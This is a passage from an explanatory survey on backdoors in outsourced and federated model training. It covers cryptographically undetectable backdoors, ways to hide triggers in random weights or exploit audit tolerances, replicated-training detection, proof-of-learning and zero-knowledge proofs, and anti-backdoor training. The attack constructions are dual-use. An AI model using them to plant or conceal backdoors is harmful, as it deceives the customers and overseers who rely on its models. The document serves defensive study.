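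*Agora* describes alerts for a rising loss or exploding gradients, but does not report that the run used SENTINEL. The loss stayed only slightly above that of a comparable data-centre run until that run ended at step 27,000. Pluralis-8B still converged by step 60,000, so sabotage evidently did not derail the training. Protection against subtler sabotage depended heavily on the check that contributors ran the original program. Software on a contributor's machine cannot by itself prove that the contributor has not altered it, and hardware attestation is one attempt to provide that proof.

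## What can a customer detect in a model that someone else trained?

A customer who hires an outside trainer usually receives only the finished model. The customer can measure its accuracy, search for triggers or read the weights. For some kinds of network, cryptographers have proved that none of these checks will reveal a backdoor unless the customer can solve problems that modern encryption relies on. A customer who keeps some control over the training has better options.

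### Why a good test score proves so little

*BadNets* showed that an accuracy test can miss a backdoor, because a well-chosen trigger almost never occurs among the test examples. Suppose one loan application in a billion contains the trigger. A test on 10,000 applications then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it, and one wrong answer would look like an ordinary error. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank in this position. The company that trained the bank's loan classifier can get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and could sell this service to applicants.

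Programs that search for triggers detect backdoors better than accuracy tests do, but they rely on assumptions about what a backdoor looks like. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a class that the model will assign to every image after an unusually small change. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) found in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* that Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models when the trainer taught the backdoor at a hundredth of the normal learning rate.

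### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether a better detector could reliably find backdoors. In their definition, a dishonest trainer replaces the agreed training program with one that produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

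The definition has two versions. Under black-box undetectability, the detector can only submit inputs and see the answers. Under white-box undetectability, it can also read every weight and the training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature, and overrides the model's normal answer if the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and the backdoored model differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. A customer who can read the weights may still find the checker, because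 the construction does not hide it.

Fine-tuning may not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can rebuild any network so that gradient descent has no effect on it. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original and takes a majority vote of their outputs. A small change to any one weight can affect at most one copy, so the vote stays the same, every gradient is zero and the weights never change. A customer who tried to fine-tune this network would probably notice that it wasn't changing.

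### Tampering only with the random numbers

The main white-box result concerns random Fourier features, a method for training a network with a single hidden layer. Its answer to an input x is the sign of

Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))

Here g_i·x multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The trainer draws every g_i and b_i at random, then trains only the output weights w_i.

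A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k and draws the g_i from a slightly different distribution, in which g_i·k is always very close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or 2.5. Adding k to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, if the inner bracket is 0.1 for some feature and g_i·k is 2.5, adding k raises the bracket to 2.6 and changes the cosine from 0.81 to −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the model's answer does too.

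The trainer otherwise uses the agreed data and algorithm. To detect the backdoor, the customer would have to distinguish the altered distribution from the normal one. Earlier research had shown that this is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of such problems. If someone found an efficient way to solve them, the backdoor would no longer be guaranteed to be undetectable.

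A customer therefore has to trust a freshly initialised model. FedRecover and the shadow model of Wang and colleagues both rely on new random weights as a clean start, which is safe only if whoever draws the random numbers is honest. In outsourced training, even a proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data would not be enough if it did not cover the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies:

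- The customer supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that it drew them properly, for which committing to a random seed in advance can help.
- Several servers generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest.

These remedies suit a trainer that only provides computing power. If the customer also pays for expertise, the trainer chooses the method, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case open.

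### How much the white-box result covers

The backdoor applies to a narrow class of models in which the random layer stays fixed during training. In most modern networks, training changes every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not establish whether a backdoor of this kind, planted in the starting weights, would survive that. They also gave a similar construction, based on a different assumption, for networks with one random layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron.

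The backdoor is also easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, which works on every other input.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, implemented the backdoor with two standard Python libraries, numpy and scipy. Their model had 64 inputs and 1,200 random features, and the key altered ten of the inputs. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key changed 86.9% of the backdoored model's answers, and better settings raised this to more than 99.8%.

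The researchers then ran six statistical tests, three to check for irregularities in the random weights and three to compare the models' behaviour. None showed a significant difference between the backdoored and clean models, and the results were similar when the researchers varied how many inputs the key altered. The attack therefore requires no special cryptographic software.

These tests are weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. Collins and colleagues ran the same tests on two clean models and again found no difference, which shows that the tests raise few false alarms but not that they can detect a backdoor. The tests were also general-purpose, not designed to find a hidden key. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions were too small to draw conclusions about cryptographic security. The case for undetectability still depends on the mathematical assumption.

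The implementation also raises doubts about how much advantage the key gives. When Collins and colleagues added a random fake key, 49% of the answers changed. This suggests that an outsider could change most answers by trying a few random shifts, although Collins and colleagues take it as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the real key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make a similar objection to the original construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They point out that an efficient outsider without the key can do better than the trainer who has it. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that using the key requires much smaller changes to the input than exploiting naturally occurring weaknesses does.

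### Extending the result to larger networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to any training method, provided that the trainer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same answers but nobody can understand how it works. A trainer could do this for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or personal data. Unlike with the backdoor for random Fourier features, seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The proof assumes a very strong form of obfuscation that remains far too slow for practical use. It also compares the backdoored network only with honest networks that are themselves obfuscated, so a customer could avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models.

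Bogdanov and colleagues studied deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and reduces n inputs to m values. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The trainer again tampers only with the random numbers for the first layer. Anyone with the backdoor key can then alter any input so that the model treats the result as almost identical to the original. Without the key, finding any such pair of inputs is infeasible under standard assumptions about lattices.

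The undetectability itself needs no such assumption. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, even a detector with unlimited computing power gains an advantage of at most about √(m/n), which is 0.1 when n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100. If the detector is equally likely to be shown an honest or a backdoored model, it will be right at most about 55% of the time.

Two papers from May 2026 studied image classifiers that people use in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues hide a small change to a pre-trained network's weights under random noise. The backdoor worked more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 over guessing. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in only some cases.

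Choudhary and colleagues' proof compares the backdoored network with a clean one that has the same kind of noise in its weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that normal training would not produce such a noisy network. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that a fair detector should not reject a network that behaves correctly just because its weights contain noise, but a cautious customer might still reject it. The backdoored networks also lost between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points of accuracy, and an ordinary accuracy test could reveal the larger losses.

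Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise by strengthening a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart. None of the defences they tried removed the backdoor without ruining the model. They conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable but could not prove it, because nobody knows what distribution the weights of a normally trained network follow.

| Work | Models covered | What the detector can examine | Basis for undetectability |
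|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers only | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | One fixed random layer | Weights and training data | Hard lattice problems |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if obfuscated | Weights | One-way functions and strong obfuscation |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights | Statistical proof |
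| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers with noise added | Weights | Difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data |
| Eggen and colleagues | Ordinary image classifiers | Weights | Conjecture |

An attacker who can only poison the data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of examples. For the attack to work, the training program must learn from those labels which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same program and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

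Kaneko's result helps mainly after an attack has been discovered, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs. It also explains why a hired trainer is more dangerous than a data supplier. To hide a backdoor behind a cryptographic problem, an attacker must control something besides the training data, such as the random numbers or the weights themselves, and a hired trainer controls both.

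### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods clean a model without first checking whether it has a backdoor. This approach comes from research on correcting unreliable programs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 10, keeping only the last digit, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 4, the user picks a random number, say 9, and asks the program for 3 + 9 and 4 − 9. The correct answers are 2 and 5. The user then asks for 2 + 5 and gets 7. All three questions are random, so it does not matter if the program is wrong on 3 + 4. The program answers all three correctly about 61% of the time, and the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result.

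Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapt this to models that predict a number from a nearly linear relationship. To check a suspicious input, the customer queries the model at two random points on a straight line through that input, then extends the line through the two outputs to estimate the correct value. For example, if there is one input variable and the true relationship is y = 2x + 1, the model might output 5 at x = 2 and 13 at x = 6. Extending the line to x = 10 gives 21, regardless of what the backdoor would have made the model output there. The customer repeats this with other points and takes the median of the estimates.

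The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, and the customer needs no new training data. But extending the line magnifies errors. With n variables, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs so that the cleaned answer is accurate to within δ. For 100 variables and an acceptable error of 1, the original model's error must be at most 0.0005 on most inputs.

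Another of their methods produces a complete clean model when a few combinations of yes-or-no inputs largely determine the answer, as in a shallow decision tree. The customer uses the suspect model only to identify which combinations matter, then estimates their importance from clean examples. The customer could identify the important combinations from any sufficiently accurate model, so the trainer can't influence the result through its choice of model.

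These methods work only if the suspect model is accurate on average, the customer knows how the inputs are distributed, and the true relationship between inputs and outputs has a suitable form, such as linear, polynomial or dependent on a few combinations of the inputs. The customer can test the first condition but usually has to assume the last. Nobody has shown that image recognition or text generation meets the last condition, so the methods do not yet cover the models that customers most often buy.

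Randomised smoothing applies to more kinds of model but offers weaker protection. The customer adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers, which can cancel the effect of a small trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this works if the noise is much larger than the change the trigger makes. However, a trainer who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the model's normal answers worse. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that a trainer can defeat the averaging by corrupting the answers to every input near a chosen target.

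### Hiring several trainers and comparing their work

A customer who can observe training in stages does not have to judge the finished model alone. In Jia and colleagues' method, Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD), the customer sends some of the work to several cloud providers and looks for results that do not fit. One provider, the primary, does the whole job:

1. The customer divides training into short stretches of k steps and collects the model from the primary after each one.
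2. For m of these stretches, the customer sends the same starting weights, data and instructions to all the other providers. With the primary, there are n providers in total.
3. The customer measures the distance between every pair of returned models. The preferred measure, Zest, compares how the models respond when parts of the same test images are hidden.
4. The customer looks for the most tightly grouped distances. If at least h providers are honest, there should be h(h − 1)/2 distances between honest models, and these should be very similar.
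5. A statistical test checks whether the primary's distances to h − 1 other models fit that group. If they do not, the customer treats the primary as malicious.

With 16 providers, eight of them honest, there are 120 distances between pairs of models, and 28 of these are between models from honest providers. Those models differ only because of chance, such as the order of the training examples. A malicious provider's model has also learned a backdoor, so it behaves differently.

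The method assumes that some providers are honest and that the customer knows the minimum number of honest ones. It also assumes that the malicious providers do not collude and that each plants a different backdoor. Under these conditions, the method can work even when most providers are malicious. In Jia and colleagues' tests, about six honest providers were enough for an accuracy above 95%, even when there were 22 providers in total. If six malicious providers had agreed on the same backdoor, their models could have formed a tight group of their own.

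In 15 runs with 16 providers each, RTTD classified 239 of the 240 providers correctly (99.6%). Half of the providers were malicious, and they used eight different backdoors. The only error was classifying an honest provider as malicious. RTTD also classified all five providers correctly when they fine-tuned a language model to sort news articles. Attackers who knew how Zest worked, and even which test images the customer used, could not make their models look honest. When the customer compared weights instead of behaviour, attackers could avoid detection by training with a very low learning rate.

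The customer can save money by checking fewer stretches, but this makes an attack easier to miss. If the primary cheats in only one stretch of a run of T steps, and the customer checks m stretches of k steps each, the chance of checking the affected stretch is mk/T. With n providers, the checks add mk(n − 1) steps. One of Jia and colleagues' set-ups had 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. With eight providers, checking five stretches would add 70,000 steps, or 78% of the original run, for an 11% chance of catching a primary that cheated in one stretch. If the primary cheated in ten stretches, the chance would be about 73%. Checking every stretch would take as much work as seven more full runs.

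Results are less reliable early in training. Jia and colleagues aren't worried by this because an early backdoor will probably fade, but that assumption is riskier if training starts from a pre-trained model. A learning rate ten times higher also made honest models too different for the method to work. Zest applies only to classifiers, and Jia and colleagues knew of no suitable measure for models that generate text or images. The customer must also give the training data to every provider, which may be unacceptable if the data are confidential.

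RTTD lets the customer choose the starting weights, so a provider cannot hide a backdoor in them. But it does not check whether those weights are clean. When Jia and colleagues gave honest providers a model that already had a backdoor, the providers rightly passed the test. A customer who downloads a backdoored model and sends it to several honest providers could therefore get back closely matching models that all still contain the backdoor.

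## Can a trainer prove that it ran the agreed training?

A customer who cannot rule out a backdoor by examining the finished model can check the training run instead. The customer and the trainer first agree on the data, the program, its settings and the random numbers. Afterwards, an auditor repeats some or all of the work, or the trainer supplies a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training.

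Neither check covers the quality of the data. An honest trainer will pass even if the agreed dataset is poisoned or the starting model is backdoored. For example, a trainer given Sanderson and colleagues' poisoned fine-tuning data could prove that it had followed the agreed procedure. These methods reduce the need to trust the trainer, but the customer still has to trust whoever supplied the data and the starting weights.

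### Keeping a log and re-running parts of it

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), the trainer saves the model's weights every k steps and records the settings and examples used in each step. An auditor then picks a segment of the log, loads the weights saved at its start, repeats the k steps and compares the result with the weights saved at its end. The customer has to trust the auditor to report honestly, and the trainer has to let the auditor see the weights and the data.

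Repeating every segment would take as much computation as the original training, so the auditor checks a sample. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the trainer cheated in ten of them. If the auditor picks 100 segments at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of missing all ten is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 459 picks. Without repeats, the chance is 35% after 100 checks, and reducing it to 1% takes about 370.

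A trainer who cheats in only one segment escapes detection by 100 checks 90% of the time. One segment may be enough for an attacker, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a working backdoor in a single round of federated training.

The original design checked the largest updates, on the theory that false ones tend to be large. Fang and colleagues showed that a trainer who knows this rule can steer the auditor towards segments the trainer has chosen. The auditor can avoid this problem by selecting segments at random after the trainer has handed over the log.

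### Why an honest re-run does not match exactly

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, the sum is 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Different types of graphics processor split long sums in different ways, so the same program with the same random seed produces slightly different weights on each type, and the differences grow as training continues.

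The auditor has to allow for rounding differences, so it accepts any segment whose two sets of end weights lie within a distance δ of each other. If δ is too small, honest trainers fail, and if it is too large, dishonest ones can pass off false steps as rounding differences. An early attack of this kind worked only with lenient settings, such as segments of 100 steps and a tolerance of 10%, and the auditor could stop it by using shorter segments. Fang and colleagues then found attacks that worked across different settings with a fraction of the computation. They conclude that a provably robust version of proof-of-learning will require a better understanding of how deep networks train.

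Those attackers wanted to fake a training log with little computation, for example to claim ownership of a stolen model. A trainer who wants to poison a model could exploit the tolerance, δ, in a different way. The auditor starts each segment from the trainer's own saved weights, so each check measures only the deviation within that segment, while the deviations add up in the model. Suppose δ is 0.03 and honest rounding accounts for 0.005. A trainer who shifts the weights by 0.02 in the same direction in each of 1,000 segments passes every check, yet moves the weights by a total of 20.

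### Proving which data the trainer used

Proof-of-learning was designed to stop trainers who want to do less computation than honest training requires. A saboteur may be willing to do more, so *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets the stricter goal that a trainer should be unable to pass off one dataset as another even with a large amount of extra computation.

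Their method removes most of the trainer's freedom to choose the random numbers. It uses a hash function H, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. The trainer computes the random seed s from the dataset d_1, …, d_a:

s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

The symbol ∘ means concatenation, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks so that it can run the same data more than once. A public program turns s into the starting weights and the order of the examples.

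Changing one example also changes the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so the trainer cannot choose convenient starting weights or design an example to push the model in a particular direction at a known point in training. This should also block the backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hid in the random numbers, because the trainer can only choose among about 4.3 billion properly generated sets of random numbers.

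Choi and colleagues also found a cheap way to spot invented checkpoints. A model fits examples it has just seen slightly better than new ones, and the effect fades later. For an example d and weights W, they measure

memorisation = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

If the loss is 3.20 on held-out text and 3.12 on an example from segment 7, the memorisation is 0.08. On average, this figure should jump at the checkpoint just after segment 7. Testing 1% of the data in every segment takes about 1.3% of the compute used in the original training, not counting any segments the auditor re-runs.

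The researchers tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps. The tests exposed logs that joined two separate runs, contained made-up checkpoints, or listed data the trainer had skipped. Undisclosed extra data were harder to find, because an auditor cannot test for examples it has not been told about. When the researchers added 50% more ordinary text to one segment, or 5% of computer code, the weights moved suspiciously far and a re-run confirmed the discrepancy.

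A small addition to a few segments would go undetected, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. This is a serious gap, given the finding that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, such as the PPO stage of preference training, because the data do not exist in advance. The trainer must trust the auditor with its data, weights and code, and the auditor needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run.

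### Making the re-run match exactly

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, remove the need for a tolerance. Their scheme is "optimistic" because the customer accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it. It works as follows:

1. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. This erases most of the differences between processors.
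2. Some values fall so close to a rounding boundary that two processors round them differently. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor does the same.
3. The trainer and the auditor each hash their saved weights and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, whose single top hash depends on every checkpoint. If the top hashes match, so do all the checkpoints.
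4. If they differ, the two parties compare smaller and smaller branches until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,000 checkpoints this takes about ten comparisons. A judge can then re-run just that stretch to see who is wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the scheme by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch and by fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. The auditor's re-run matched the trainer's run exactly across three types of Nvidia processor. With the scheme, the work took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

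For ResNet-50, the rounding log took more than 90 megabytes per step even after compression. Training for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 64 takes about 78,000 steps, so the full log would exceed 7 terabytes. The auditor needed only about 25 of the logged corrections per step.

At least one of the auditors the customer consults must be honest and must repeat the entire run. A dishonest trainer could also falsify the rounding log. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could then only choose among slightly different versions of an honestly trained model, and could not plant a backdoor of its choice, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

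### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, return to spot checks with a tolerance but measure the differences in another way. Before the job starts, the customer or a delegate runs a short stretch of honest training on several types of processor and records how much the gradients differ. The job then proceeds in four stages:

1. The customer publishes the starting model, data, settings, random seeds and permitted gradient differences.
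2. The trainer does the work, saves a checkpoint every s steps and posts hashes of the checkpoints on a blockchain, a public record that it cannot alter later.
3. A random number that nobody could have known beforehand selects some segments. Each member of a committee re-runs them.
4. The members compute the gradient at their own end weights and at the trainer's, using the same batch. They compare the two for each weight, or for a random sample of weights, and reject the segment if any percentile of the differences exceeds its limit. The trainer then loses its fee and some or all of a deposit.

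Using many percentiles helps because a single overall distance can conceal large changes to a few weights.

In the checked segments, OVIG detected every trainer who dropped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, secretly used lower precision or altered the inputs. With the tightest limits, it wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest trainers' segments. This rate reached 1.1% when Su and colleagues reused limits they had set on a different dataset.

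In a harder test, the attacker knew the limits and steered the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as those limits allowed. The attacker targeted the 100 examples that the model got right with the least confidence. With no checks, the attack changed 86% of these answers on the language model Qwen3-4B, and OVIG reduced this to zero. A check based on the distance between weights also stopped the attack when every step was a separate segment. With segments of 2,000 steps, the attack succeeded every time against the distance check, while OVIG still blocked it completely.

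The attack also succeeded 86% of the time against Choi and colleagues' memorisation test, and 64% of the time against the replicated training described in the previous section. Su and colleagues did not test Choi and colleagues' full protocol, which also includes re-running suspicious segments.

In a modelled run of a million steps, having a five-member committee check 5% of the segments increased the total computation by 14.3%. If each segment were 2,000 steps long, the committee would check 25 of the 500 segments. It would have a 5% chance of catching a trainer who cheated in one segment, and about a 40% chance if the trainer cheated in ten.

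OVIG relies on the deposit to make such odds acceptable. Su and colleagues calculate that a deposit of about $493 is enough in their example, but the amount needed depends on what the trainer stands to gain. By their formula, if a backdoor hidden in one segment were worth $1 million to the trainer, the fee and the deposit would have to total about $21 million. The scheme is therefore better at deterring trainers tempted to cut corners than determined saboteurs.

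The customer must trust most of the committee, and the committee must confirm that the limits were set honestly. Everyone who checks the run can also see the data.

### Proofs without a re-run

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The trainer first publishes cryptographic commitments to the data and the weights, which hide them but prevent the trainer from swapping them later. The trainer then proves that each training step follows from the one before. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights, and with far less work than repeating the training. The customer must still trust the cryptography and its implementation, and must know that the committed data are the agreed ones.

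Producing the proof takes the most computation. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do it for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which handles deep networks. An announcement from the cryptology association IACR (2023) describes another system, zkDL. The other figures in the table come from a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

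| System | Type of model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | About 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour for commitments | Training of the model |
| ZKAudit | Image classifier | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes | One training step |
| Kaizen | Image classifier | 10 million | 15 minutes | One training step |
| zkDL | 16-layer network | 200 million | Under 1 minute | One training step |
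| zkLLMPoT | Language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | One test of the finished model |
| zkLLMPoT | Language model | 13 billion | 131 seconds | One test of the finished model |

At 15 minutes per step, proving a single pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 images in batches of 16 would take about a month. At one minute per step, proving a run of 18,000 steps would take 12.5 days. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs that a model gave a particular answer. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that some systems save time by proving only randomly chosen steps. As with any spot check, a trainer can then escape detection if the steps it faked are not chosen.

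Fine-tuning may be easier to prove. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves every part of a LoRA training step, including the gradients and weight changes, for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. LoRA helps because it trains so few weights. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every gradient calculation in training a large language model, but their comparison omits zkLoRA.

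Their own system avoids the problem by proving something weaker. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves what loss the model achieves on it. The trainer has to commit first because it could otherwise tune the model to the text. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took, but the proof doesn't show how the trainer produced the weights. A backdoored model would pass unless the test text contained the trigger. The times in the table are estimates. Liang and colleagues measured the main operations separately on artificial inputs and added up the results.

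### When the server has to prove what it did

In federated training, clients usually have to trust the server to apply its defence honestly. In *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed CustodianFL, in which the server gives the clients a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the defence correctly.

The filter has two stages. The server first computes the cosine similarity between each client's new model and two references, the last global model and that client's previous model. If any similarity falls below a threshold, the server measures each new model's distance from the last global model. It removes every client whose distance exceeds μ + λσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances. In the first round there is no earlier model, so the server always runs the second stage, using a reference built with Multi-Krum.

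Much of the proof concerns matrix multiplication, which Han and colleagues check with Freivalds' algorithm. To check that AB = C, the algorithm tests whether A(Bv) = Cv for a random vector v. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion, and an incorrect C is very unlikely to pass. The server derives v from a hash of the matrices, so it cannot choose a v that would let an incorrect C pass.

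The server took 33 seconds to produce the proof for a small image classifier and 100 seconds for ResNet-56, and checking took 3 milliseconds. These times cover only the second-to-last layer, which in the small classifier has 7,936 of about 1.2 million weights. Han and colleagues recommend examining the whole model when attackers know the defence, which would make the proofs take longer.

Clients no longer have to trust the server to run the filter, but they still need the filter to work. The filter assumes that at least half the clients are honest, and it requires the server to read individual updates, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. The recommended setting, λ = 0.5, is also strict. If every client were honest and the distances followed a normal distribution, the second stage would remove about 31% of these honest clients, and a proof would confirm that the server had followed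 the rules in removing them. Each client also needs a way to check that the server used the update it sent.

Clients could in principle prove their own training to the server. Malicious clients could then no longer write updates by hand and could only poison their data, as Wang and colleagues assumed for their two-model defence. At Kaizen's speed, however, a client that took 20 local steps would need five hours per round to produce the proof. A client that had relabelled its stop signs as speed-limit signs would also still produce a valid proof.

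## When is a trusted training environment needed, and what does it leave unprotected?

A trusted training environment can be the defender's own computer, where the defender controls how the program treats every example, or someone else's computer with hardware that stops its owner from altering the program. The defender's own computer is enough if only the data are suspect. A customer who doesn't trust whoever runs the machine needs either such hardware or a proof of training.

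### Defences that only an honest trainer can run

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that a defender who runs the training can change the loss function, the algorithm and the order of the steps. Anti-backdoor learning and decoupled training use this control to defend against poisoned data without needing any examples known to be clean. Both assume that the attacker can change only the dataset.

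Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that networks learn a backdoor faster than they learn the real task. They poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10 with nine backdoors. For six of them, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. A trigger is usually a simple pattern that always comes with the same label, whereas images of birds, for example, vary a great deal.

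Simply deleting the examples with the lowest loss does not work. Some poisoned examples keep a high loss, and a few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If the defender waits longer, many clean examples also reach a low loss. Anti-backdoor learning therefore widens the gap first and then makes the network unlearn the backdoor:

1. For the first 20 of 100 passes, the program holds each example's loss near 0.5. If the loss is higher, training lowers it as usual. If it is lower, the program reverses the step and pushes the loss back up. Clean examples stay near the limit, while poisoned ones drop so fast that they fall through it.
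2. The program then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. For the remaining 80 passes, it minimises the average loss on the other 99% minus the average loss on the isolated 1%. It thus learns from most of the data and unlearns the isolated part.

If 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned, the program isolates only 500 images, so at least 4,500 poisoned ones remain in the data it learns from. The method still works because all the poisoned images connect a trigger to the same label, and unlearning that connection on a few of them weakens it for the rest. It cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7%, and accuracy was slightly higher than without the defence. On entirely clean data, it lowered accuracy by less than one point. The most resistant attack still worked 30% of the time. With 70% of the data poisoned, two of the four attacks tested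 worked more than 60% of the time.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, prevent the network from connecting the trigger with the label in the first place:

1. The program removes all labels and trains most of the network to recognise altered versions of the same picture as belonging together. The alterations also tend to damage the trigger.
2. It freezes that part of the network and trains only the final layers, this time with the labels. It then marks the half of the examples with the lowest loss as credible.
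3. It trains the whole network again, using the labels of the credible half and only the pictures from the other half.

In anti-backdoor learning, a low loss suggests that an example is poisoned, whereas here it suggests that the example is clean. Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on pictures of cars and labels them as birds. A network that learns from the labels soon learns to associate the sticker with "bird", so its loss on these pictures falls. If the network first learns without labels, it groups the pictures with the other cars, and the loss for the label "bird" stays high.

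In tests on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the backdoors worked less than 2% of the time. The defence lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two to five points. When Huang and colleagues trained the first part of the network with labels, the backdoors worked at least 98% of the time, so most of the protection comes from removing the labels. They also tested an attacker who had the entire clean dataset and designed a trigger to defeat the first stage, and that backdoor worked 1% of the time.

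These are the designers' own results on image classifiers, and how well each method works depends on the kind of poison. Secure-CHG, the federated defence that changes its method during training, relies on poisoned examples being hard to fit, whereas Li, Koren and colleagues found them easy to fit. Both can be right, because a sticker gives the network a shortcut, while the network has to memorise dogs relabelled as cats with no sticker. The number lists that gave a language model a hidden preference for German might not be detectable from their loss, since they had no visible effect until the researchers added clean lists.

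Early backdoors in federated training often faded after the attackers left, but a model that uses a fixed dataset is trained on the poisoned examples again in every pass, so waiting for the poison's effect to fade is no substitute for these methods.

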